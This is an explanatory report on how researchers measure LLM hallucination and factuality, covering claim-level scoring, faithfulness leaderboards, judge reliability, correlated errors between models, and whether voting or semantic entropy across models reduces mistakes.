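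Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies using the medians from different groups of models, and the untrained model's F1@K ranged from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K = 29. They kept K at 20 in their main comparison, where adding one more model would have raised it to 23 and made the only meaningful improvement statistically insignificant.

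Even so, F1@K detects some failures that precision misses. One training method, FAITH, made a model answer in a few words. Its biographies had the highest precision of any method, 0.37, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims. Their F1@20 was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model.

Most of FAITH's answers to more general instructions contained no checkable claims. Precision is undefined for such answers because T is zero, so evaluators need a rule for handling them. FAITH's average precision was 0.10 when Amatya and colleagues counted these answers as zero and 0.78 when they left them out.

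### What to do with claims that no source settles

No source is likely to settle whether Baker knew a whistling riveter. A grader can count such an unverifiable claim as false, ignore it or report it separately. Without the duplicate, the bridge answer has two supported claims, one contradicted and one unverifiable. Its precision is 50% if the grader counts the unverifiable claim as false and 67% if the grader ignores it. Reporting it separately gives 50% supported, 25% contradicted and 25% unverifiable.

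FActScore and VeriScore give no credit for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, so a true statement without evidence gets the same label as a fabricated one. Some evaluators use more labels but still credit only supported claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, separates irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual claims but counts all three against the answer.

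*Trust Before Fusion* (2026) gives half credit for a partly supported claim and none for an uncertain one. But when its judge grades a whole answer, "uncertain" earns a quarter of a point, on the grounds that a hedged answer still conveys some information. Jang and colleagues report contradictions and fabrications separately, which matters because one of their clinical systems reduced contradictions but increased fabrications.

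Counting claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts as false works well only when the source covers most of what an answer might include. Ignoring these claims lets a model invent obscure details without being penalized. Reporting them separately avoids both problems but doesn't produce a single number for ranking models.

The choice of source can make a large difference to measured precision. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies twice, first against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. Models trained with two of the methods scored below the untrained model when checked against the web, but above it when checked against Wikipedia.

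Min and colleagues found signs of this problem in 2023, when they examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. The relevant Wikipedia pages didn't mention seven of them, such as a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. Jang and colleagues reduce the problem by using a second reference. If the material supplied with a medical question doesn't settle a claim, their judge checks the claim against passages from a collection of about 347,000, drawn from textbooks and a clinical reference work.

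### How web access changes the rate

The sources available to the model matter too. In 2025 OpenAI published its models' hallucination rates on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, both with and without web browsing. LongFact has two parts, one about concepts and one about specific objects.

| Model | Browsing | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | no | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
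| o3 | yes | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | no | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | yes | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Newer models have since replaced both, but the pattern is still informative. Browsing cut o3's rate by about three quarters on biographies and by about a quarter on LongFact concepts, probably because the biography prompts include many obscure people, and a model can find much more about them by searching than it learned in training. Browsing also narrowed the gap between the two models on biographies from about 20 percentage points to less than 5. Comparisons of models' hallucination rates therefore need to specify whether the models could search.

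### Testing summaries and answers based on documents

A model that browses has to find a good source and then report it accurately. Faithfulness tests give every model the same document, so they measure only the accuracy of the reporting.

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, has run a leaderboard for summaries since 2023. It launched the current version in late 2025, after the top models' scores had become too close to separate. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Vectara instructs the model to use only the article, to infer nothing and to keep the summary to at most a fifth of the article's length.

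Vectara's detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries below that threshold. The rate leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate.

At launch, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Several much more capable models did worse, including Gemini 3 Pro (13.6%) and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 (all above 10%). Longer and more complex articles led to more hallucinated summaries.

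These figures can't be compared with the share of false claims in an answer, because a single unfaithful claim can make a whole summary count as hallucinated. If each of a summary's 20 claims had an independent 0.5% chance of being unfaithful, about 10% of summaries would contain at least one unfaithful claim.

Vectara runs a second leaderboard with a different judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, a judge model that receives human-annotated examples of hallucinations before it grades new text. It covers summaries, question answering and descriptions of structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

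Google's FACTS tests cover both faithfulness and factuality. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four: Grounding checks long answers based on a supplied document, Parametric checks recall, Search checks answers found with a search tool, and Multimodal checks answers to questions about images. The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four scores. According to Google DeepMind (2025), 3,513 examples are public, and the data science platform Kaggle holds a private set and runs the tests.

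To pass an item in the Grounding test, a response must fulfil the user's request and be fully supported by the document. The first condition stops a model from passing with an evasive answer that contains almost nothing to check. In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0% and o3 with 36.2%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter on AI evaluations.

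Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 26% of the Grounding items but had a hallucination rate below 7% on FaithJudge. The two tests use different documents, tasks and judges, and responses also fail Grounding if they don't do what the user asked.

The FACTS results also show that models with similar faithfulness can differ widely in factual recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9% and 69.0% on Grounding, but 30.7% and 76.4% on Parametric.

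The Multimodal test measures recall against a list of essential facts that people write for each question, instead of using one K for every question. When a user asks what a pictured locomotive is and when it was introduced, the essential facts are its identity and the year 1949. One model identified the locomotive but gave the wrong dates, so it covered half the essential facts and contradicted one. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing.

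Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of responses, compared with 60% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (65% compared with 59%). Their overall accuracy was similar, at 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for GPT-5. A list of essential facts suits each question better than a fixed number of claims, but a list has to be written for each question.

### Errors in splitting and relevance

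The claims extracted from an answer can be faulty before anyone checks them. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two members of the team examined 300 extracted claims by hand and agreed that 24 weren't claims. In one biography, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported.

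A claim can also be true but irrelevant. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The answer contained no facts about Suarez, but it scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the training reward. On a short-answer test, it would probably count as an abstention.

Researchers disagree about whether to filter out irrelevant claims, as SAFE does. Zhao and colleagues found no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied, so they left the filter out of BAFE. Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant but supported claims in roughly two fifths of the biographies from every method that produced long answers. The difference may come from the models. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Amatya and colleagues used a model with eight billion parameters, which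 probably stored less information about obscure people and so produced more padding.

Filtering also removed many relevant claims along with the padding. It lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions, but the human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals they could settle.

### How closely judges agree with people

Min and colleagues validated their automatic FActScore by comparing its average with the human average, and their best version for each model came within 2 percentage points. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so comparing the labels claim by claim is a stricter test. Labelling claims at random would have put InstructGPT's score within 7.5 points of the human figure, closer than one of the automatic judges they tried, which was off by 14.1 points.

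| Evaluator | Claims compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 786 | 70% |
| SAFE | 786 | 84% |
| BAFE | 786 | 89% |
| VeriScore | 203 | 84% |

The first three results are from Zhao and colleagues, whose three annotators could use the whole internet. FActScore was at a disadvantage because it could use only Wikipedia. The VeriScore result is from Amatya and colleagues and covers only claims on which their two annotators agreed, which were probably the easier ones. VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%. The annotators agreed with each other on 78%, so an evaluator could hardly be expected to do much better.

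The annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's decisions to accept a claim but only 65% of its decisions to reject one. At those rates, if VeriScore accepted 50 of an answer's 100 claims, about 66 claims would be supported, so the score would understate precision by 16 points. The size of this error also depends on how many claims VeriScore rejects, so it can differ between the systems being compared.

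The judges in the FACTS Multimodal test have a similar weakness. Cheng and colleagues found that people confirmed only 63% of the contradictions the judge reported, and that the judge found 78% of the contradictions people had marked. Jang and colleagues compared their judge with two annotators on 150 medical claims and found that it agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Their judge was worse at spotting contradictions between claims in the same answer, so they treat those results with caution.

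## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. An eighteenth-century theorem covers the case where voters' errors are independent, and a simple extension shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit of combining them.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analysed a jury voting on a question with two possible answers. If each juror is right more often than not, and the jurors err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, approaching 100%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces much of the appeal of large panels of models to this theorem.

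Suppose three models each answer 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

The three models together are wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one model. Five such models would be wrong 5.8% of the time, and nine would be wrong 2.0%.

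Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if models' errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models available.

### What shared errors cost

Turkmen and colleagues represent shared errors with a one-factor Gaussian model. For each question, model j has a hidden score:

Z_j = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ_j

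U is the same for every model and represents whatever makes the question misleading to all of them. ξ_j is noise that affects only model j. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model with error rate e answers wrongly when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(e), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When the latent correlation r is 0, the errors are independent, and when it is 1, models with the same error rate are wrong on exactly the same questions.

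In an unlimited panel, the individual noise averages out. The majority is then wrong whenever U is low enough to make each model more likely to be wrong than right, which happens when U is below Φ⁻¹(e)/√r. The panel's error rate is therefore:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√r)

For an error rate of 20%, Φ⁻¹(e) is −0.84. At r = 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives −1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is about 11.7%. Turkmen and colleagues derive this limit for the best possible voting rule, so counting the votes differently can't lower it. Even an unlimited panel with shared errors is therefore wrong more often than three independent models. Three models with a latent correlation of 0.5 are wrong 16.1% of the time, so they lose most of the benefit of voting.

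Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the same limit for majority voting and measure the correlations. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. The latent correlation between open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from different families averaged about 0.58 to 0.60. At that level, an unlimited panel of models that are each wrong 20% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time. Correlations varied widely between pairs, and over the middle 90% of them, that error rate ranged from about 4% to 18%.

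The one-factor model underestimates how often every language model in a large panel fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the 2.1% that the one-factor model predicted. This ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 17 such problems, but its 90% interval, 1.7 to 3.4, excludes 1.

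The prediction can fail because correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often larger groups are all wrong together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, an eighth of them, or none. Chen attributes the excess to problems that every model gets wrong.

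### When wrong answers can scatter

Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer. An open-ended question has many possible wrong answers, so models can all be wrong but give different answers, as the three chatbots did about "PGGB".

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models how often wrong models agree using a parameter s, the probability that a wrong model gives the particular wrong answer that other wrong models also tend to give. The chance that all M models agree on that answer is sᴹ times the chance that all of them are wrong. Three models with 20% error rates and a latent correlation of 0.5 are all wrong on 5.0% of questions. On yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, they agree whenever they are all wrong. On open questions, if s is 0.5, they all give the same wrong answer to only 0.6% of questions.

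Liu measured how often four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It happened 4.0% of the time on OlympiadBench, another set of mathematics problems with open answers, so open answers don't guarantee that models will make different mistakes. The rate was 3.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question.

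The multiple-choice results may overstate how often models share errors, because there could have been a fault in how the answers were extracted or graded. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, while the models in Chen's study averaged 66% on a subset of the same test.

Open questions also make it more likely that every model is wrong. Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, a panel of five judge models marked every model wrong on 10 questions (12.7%). When many models guess among four options, at least one will often be right by luck, but this is much less likely when they have to write their own answers.

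Models can share errors in numerical estimates even when no two numbers match, because they may all guess too high or all guess too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested Fermi estimation, in which models make rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two samples from one model and at 0.59 between samples from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates provide only about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

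### Why raw agreement overstates shared error

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each is right on half the questions and their errors are also independent, their results match on 50%.

Error consistency, a measure first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

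k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If the two 90% models agree on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which means they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their measure, CAPA, counts agreement only when models choose the same option. It also uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so a model that narrowly prefers A counts as similar to one that narrowly prefers B. Its estimate of how often models would agree by chance assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

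A simpler approach is to consider only the questions that both models get wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculate how often two models choose the same wrong option on those questions. With four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

Other studies report two kinds of correlation. A plain correlation compares the models' right and wrong marks directly, while a latent correlation estimates how closely the hidden scores behind those marks are related. For models with a 20% error rate, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a plain correlation of about 0.29. On Chen's mathematics problems, the average latent correlation was 0.78 and the average plain correlation was 0.53. Using the plain value in the one-factor model by mistake would make complete failures look 32 times as common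 as predicted, instead of 2.5 times.

Researchers often convert the average plain correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent models:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As a panel grows, its effective number of independent models approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' votes. A panel with a correlation of 0.4 is therefore equivalent to at most 2.5 independent models. This equivalence describes how much the panel's average vote varies by chance, and it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

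### How often two wrong models agree

The largest comparison, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, used existing results from public leaderboards. It covered 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, which is run by Stanford University, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

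Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend, including among models from different developers and with different architectures.

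Both analyses use multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. The rate expected by chance was 27% to 38%, after allowing for each model's tendency to favour certain option letters. Each pair had only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong, and the excess over chance was statistically significant for two of the three pairs.

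Models even tend to agree about things that don't exist. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and mark one answer to each as correct. The models then answered one another's questions. When they gave an answer, it matched the marked one 54% of the time, against 25% by chance. The match rose to 86% when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

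The wording of the options explains part of this. The marked answer was often the longest, especially in questions based on a paragraph. On a sample of 340 questions, people who guessed picked the marked answer 35% of the time on direct questions and 55% on paragraph-based ones. The models did much better than people on both types. The effect also appeared when models answered without seeing any options. It suggests that models can agree on a hallucination without having learned the same false fact, because they rate the same invented details as plausible.

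### Judges and forecasters

Judge models on a panel also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96.

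All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. However, the reference answers were human opinions, and a third of the items were the ones people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), language models judged which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The 0.56 estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68) because each of the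 three made only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Part of such a correlation can come from the events themselves, because two forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will be off by the same amount whether or not it happens.

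### Where shared errors come from

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation, but researchers can rarely test it directly, because most companies don't publish their training data.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they were 6.6 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had the same developer, and 7.6 points more likely if they had the same basic architecture. Pairs with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, far above the 13% expected by chance. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5.

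Tempting wrong answers probably explain much of the remaining agreement. The usual chance level is calculated as if all wrong options were equally likely, but people who write test questions try to include tempting ones, so even two models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for instance, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

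Models sometimes make the same mistake because they share habits. Liu found that unanimous errors on GPQA came from common conventions, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. In Kohli's study, 51% of the confusions on items that every judge got wrong came from finding a contradiction where there was none.

Attractive wrong options may also help explain why agreement rises with accuracy. A weak model makes many haphazard errors, while a strong one may fail mainly on questions where a wrong option is close to the right one. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate this effect from other causes.

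Difficulty alone seems to explain little of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled the errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how difficult an item is for models, so Hossain and colleagues' results are also useful because they measured difficulty by weaker models' errors. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

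The evidence about later training is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on human preferences, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Zhou and colleagues found that some models could answer invented questions well even before instruction training, so pretraining must account for part of the similarity.

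Some apparent shared errors come from the test itself. Ding found a question on which every model chose D although the answer key listed B, and suspected that some keys were wrong. The models also avoided option D wherever it appeared, so two models could choose the same wrong letter without sharing a belief about the subject. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On some, nearly all the models chose the same option, while on others their answers were spread out. Counting only how often all the models fail would not distinguish these cases.

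### Does mixing developers help?

Errors are usually more independent across different models than across repeated samples from one model. Choosing those models from different developers adds much less independence. The table shows average correlations between errors. Studies use different tasks and measures, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Same model, sampled repeatedly | Different models, same developer or family | Different developers or families |
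|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, reasoning tests | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen, mixed tests | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Li and Hai, latent correlation | 1.00 (median) | – | 0.58–0.60 |

Li and Hai also adjusted for task and capability to test whether models from the same family shared more errors, but the estimated effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hossain and colleagues studied small open-weight judges and found that those from the same family had more similar errors on one dataset and less similar errors on another.

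*HalluScore* (2026) gives stronger support for mixing model families. It tested free-form answers and found that two Qwen models' hallucinations overlapped on 70% of questions and two DeepSeek models' on 66%, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. These figures aren't adjusted for how often each model hallucinates, and GPT-5 hallucinated less often, so it had fewer errors that could overlap.

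Model family can also be a misleading guide to whether two models make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Testing candidate models on the same questions with known answers is a better way to find a pair that makes different errors.

Mixing strong and weak models can produce a very low correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between frontier and small open-weight judges, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The low correlation is partly due to the difference in accuracy. If one judge is wrong 8% of the time and another 34%, their plain correlation can't exceed about 0.41, even if the weaker judge repeats every one of the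 stronger judge's errors. The weaker judge also makes many errors that the stronger one doesn't, which lower the correlation and raise the effective number of judges but don't help the panel find the right answer.

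## What does agreement or disagreement between models tell us?

A system that collects several answers to the same question can give the user the most common one, or it can treat disagreement as a warning and withhold the answer or look for evidence. Voting reduces hallucinations only if the most common answer is right more often than a single model's answer would be. Treating disagreement as a warning can be useful even when none of the models can answer correctly.

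### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

Self-consistency takes a vote among several samples from one model. The share of samples that match the winning answer also gives a rough measure of confidence. If eight of ten samples give 1890 as the opening year of the Forth Bridge, the agreement is 80%.

Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect arbitrary errors, also takes account of how the remaining samples are spread. A program first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "1890" and "It opened in 1890" count as one answer. If Pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is:

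SE = −Σ Pᵢ × log Pᵢ

The entropy is zero when all the samples mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. With natural logarithms, ten samples about the bridge could give these results:

| Samples | Most common answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 ten times | 1890 | 0 |
| 1890 eight times, 1889 twice | 1890 | 0.50 |
| 1890 four times, 1889 three times, 1887 three times | 1890 | 1.09 |
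| 1889 ten times | 1889 | 0 |

A system that abstains when entropy exceeds 0.6 would give the right answer in the first two cases and withhold it in the third. In the last case it would give the wrong year, because a model that always makes the same mistake has the same low entropy as one that is always right.

### Pooling samples from several models

Adding other models might expose such repeated mistakes. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) divide a fixed number of samples evenly among several models and pool the answers. The system returns the most common answer and uses the entropy of the pool as a sign of possible hallucination.

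Suppose the correct year is 1890, but model A gives 1889 in all 12 of its samples. If eight of those samples are replaced with four each from models B and C, which always give 1890, the pool contains 1890 eight times and 1889 four times. The vote switches to the right year, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.64. If B and C also always gave 1889, the vote would still be wrong and the entropy would still be 0.

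Till and colleagues tested teams drawn from 15 models on 11 tasks, with 40 samples per question. They compared each team with each of its members working alone, given the same number of samples. The hardest comparison was with the team's best member, which they identified from the test results. Someone choosing a model in advance often wouldn't know which member that was.

They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a signal no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. For example, if two right answers have entropies of 0 and 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.64, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible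 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The main results come from 586 teams of strong, well-matched models. Till and colleagues chose them using a separate test of 1,000 questions from ten subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Within each team, the members' scores had to average at least 70 out of 100, with a standard deviation of no more than 5. The table compares these teams with 1,000 random ones. The changes are relative, so a 1.3% gain over a member with 75% accuracy is about one percentage point.

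| Compared with the best member | Strong, well-matched teams | Random teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with higher accuracy | 92% | 66% |
| Average change in accuracy | +1.3% | +0.2% |
| Teams with higher AUROC | 92% | 8% |
| Average change in AUROC | +1.8% | −4.0% |

Random teams usually gave a worse warning signal than their best member because weaker models often disagree with right answers, which raises the entropy of answers the system should trust. One team of weaker models had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.69 for one of its members alone. But when that team agreed almost completely, its answers were more likely to be right than the answers that member repeated consistently. Till and colleagues found the same pattern in other teams.

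Strong models gained more than weak ones from multi-model collaboration. Till and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat their hallucinations more consistently than weak ones do, which leaves more errors that can be detected only by using another model.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than 586 independent experiments would be, because the teams share members and answered the same questions. The selection test also resembled the final one, since eight of the 11 tasks were other MMLU subjects. The other three were GPQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Till and colleagues used only tasks on which a program could compare answers, and all except GSM8K appear to have been multiple choice. The results therefore show little about questions that models must answer in their own words.

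### Polls that didn't help

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They took 25 samples per question from each of five open-weight models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. No voting rule consistently beat a single sample, although polling one model took 25 times as much compute. Pooling all five models' answers, for 125 votes per question, didn't consistently help either.

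Each question had two possible answers. The questions included 100 factual ones from BoolQ, 100 everyday scenarios from Com2Sense to judge as plausible or not, 100 forecasts of events after the models' training, and 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On BoolQ, voting raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% and left another's at 70%. On Com2Sense, it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 52% to 28%.

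Voting magnifies even a slight tendency towards the wrong answer. If each sample has a 45% chance of being right, a majority vote over 25 samples is right only about 31% of the time.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried rules that use more than the votes. Two relied on the models' stated confidence. Another, called "surprisingly popular", picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say "yes", but the group predicts on average that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks it.

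The rule depends on a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong, but the models rarely included such a minority. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, but on the other sets it did no better than chance. The models were better at predicting other models' answers than at telling whether an answer was right.

Voting had little chance of succeeding on two of the four sets. Humanity's Last Exam contains questions selected because leading models failed them, which makes shared errors more likely, and the pooled models answered only 5.7% of these questions correctly. On the forecasts, individual models were no better than chance, so they had little knowledge to combine. The other two sets were small, and their 95% confidence intervals for voting were about 16 to 20 points wide, so the study could not have detected a one-point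 gain like the one Till and colleagues found. The study is good evidence against large, dependable gains from polling, but it can't rule out small ones.

The version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML has a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its summary for general readers again treats agreement as a possible warning that a question needs extra checking, not as proof that an answer is true. It proposes looking for questions on which models are likely to share a mistake, then searching for evidence or asking a person.

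### A vote with unequal members

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The majority vote scored 0.843, lower than the 0.905 scored by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study interprets as a sign that the group "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it.

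The 98.4% figure doesn't show that a better way of combining the answers could have come close to 98%. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Whether majority voting helps depends on what it is compared with. The study concludes that it "does not help", but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about 10 points above their average of 0.746. It lost to the best four because they shared the vote with models that scored as low as 0.577. The same pattern held for the accuracy of Till and colleagues' random teams. All of them beat their median member, by 7.7% on average, but only two thirds beat their best one. Voting is therefore useful for someone who doesn't know which model suits their questions, but someone who has tested the models may do better using only the best one.

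### Why votes work better in mathematics

Liu found much larger gains from combining models, mainly on mathematics. In one experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared two ways of choosing one. Self-consistency picked the most common answer. The other method used three other models, which each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and picked the candidate that matched the most of their answers.

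| Test | Self-consistency | Agreement with other models |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3% | 35.9% |

Some of the improvement may come from consulting models that are better than Qwen at these problems. In another experiment, a group of four models, each answering once, scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3% for 32 samples of Qwen. But when Liu removed Qwen from the group, its accuracy rose to about 77%, so Qwen was a weak standard of comparison on this test.

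A fairer test compares a group of different models with the average score from sampling each of those models the same number of times. The mixed groups scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. The large benefit therefore comes from one test with only 30 problems. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in strength.

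Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to programs that can check the answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Liu's results the models' agreement helped without any such program.

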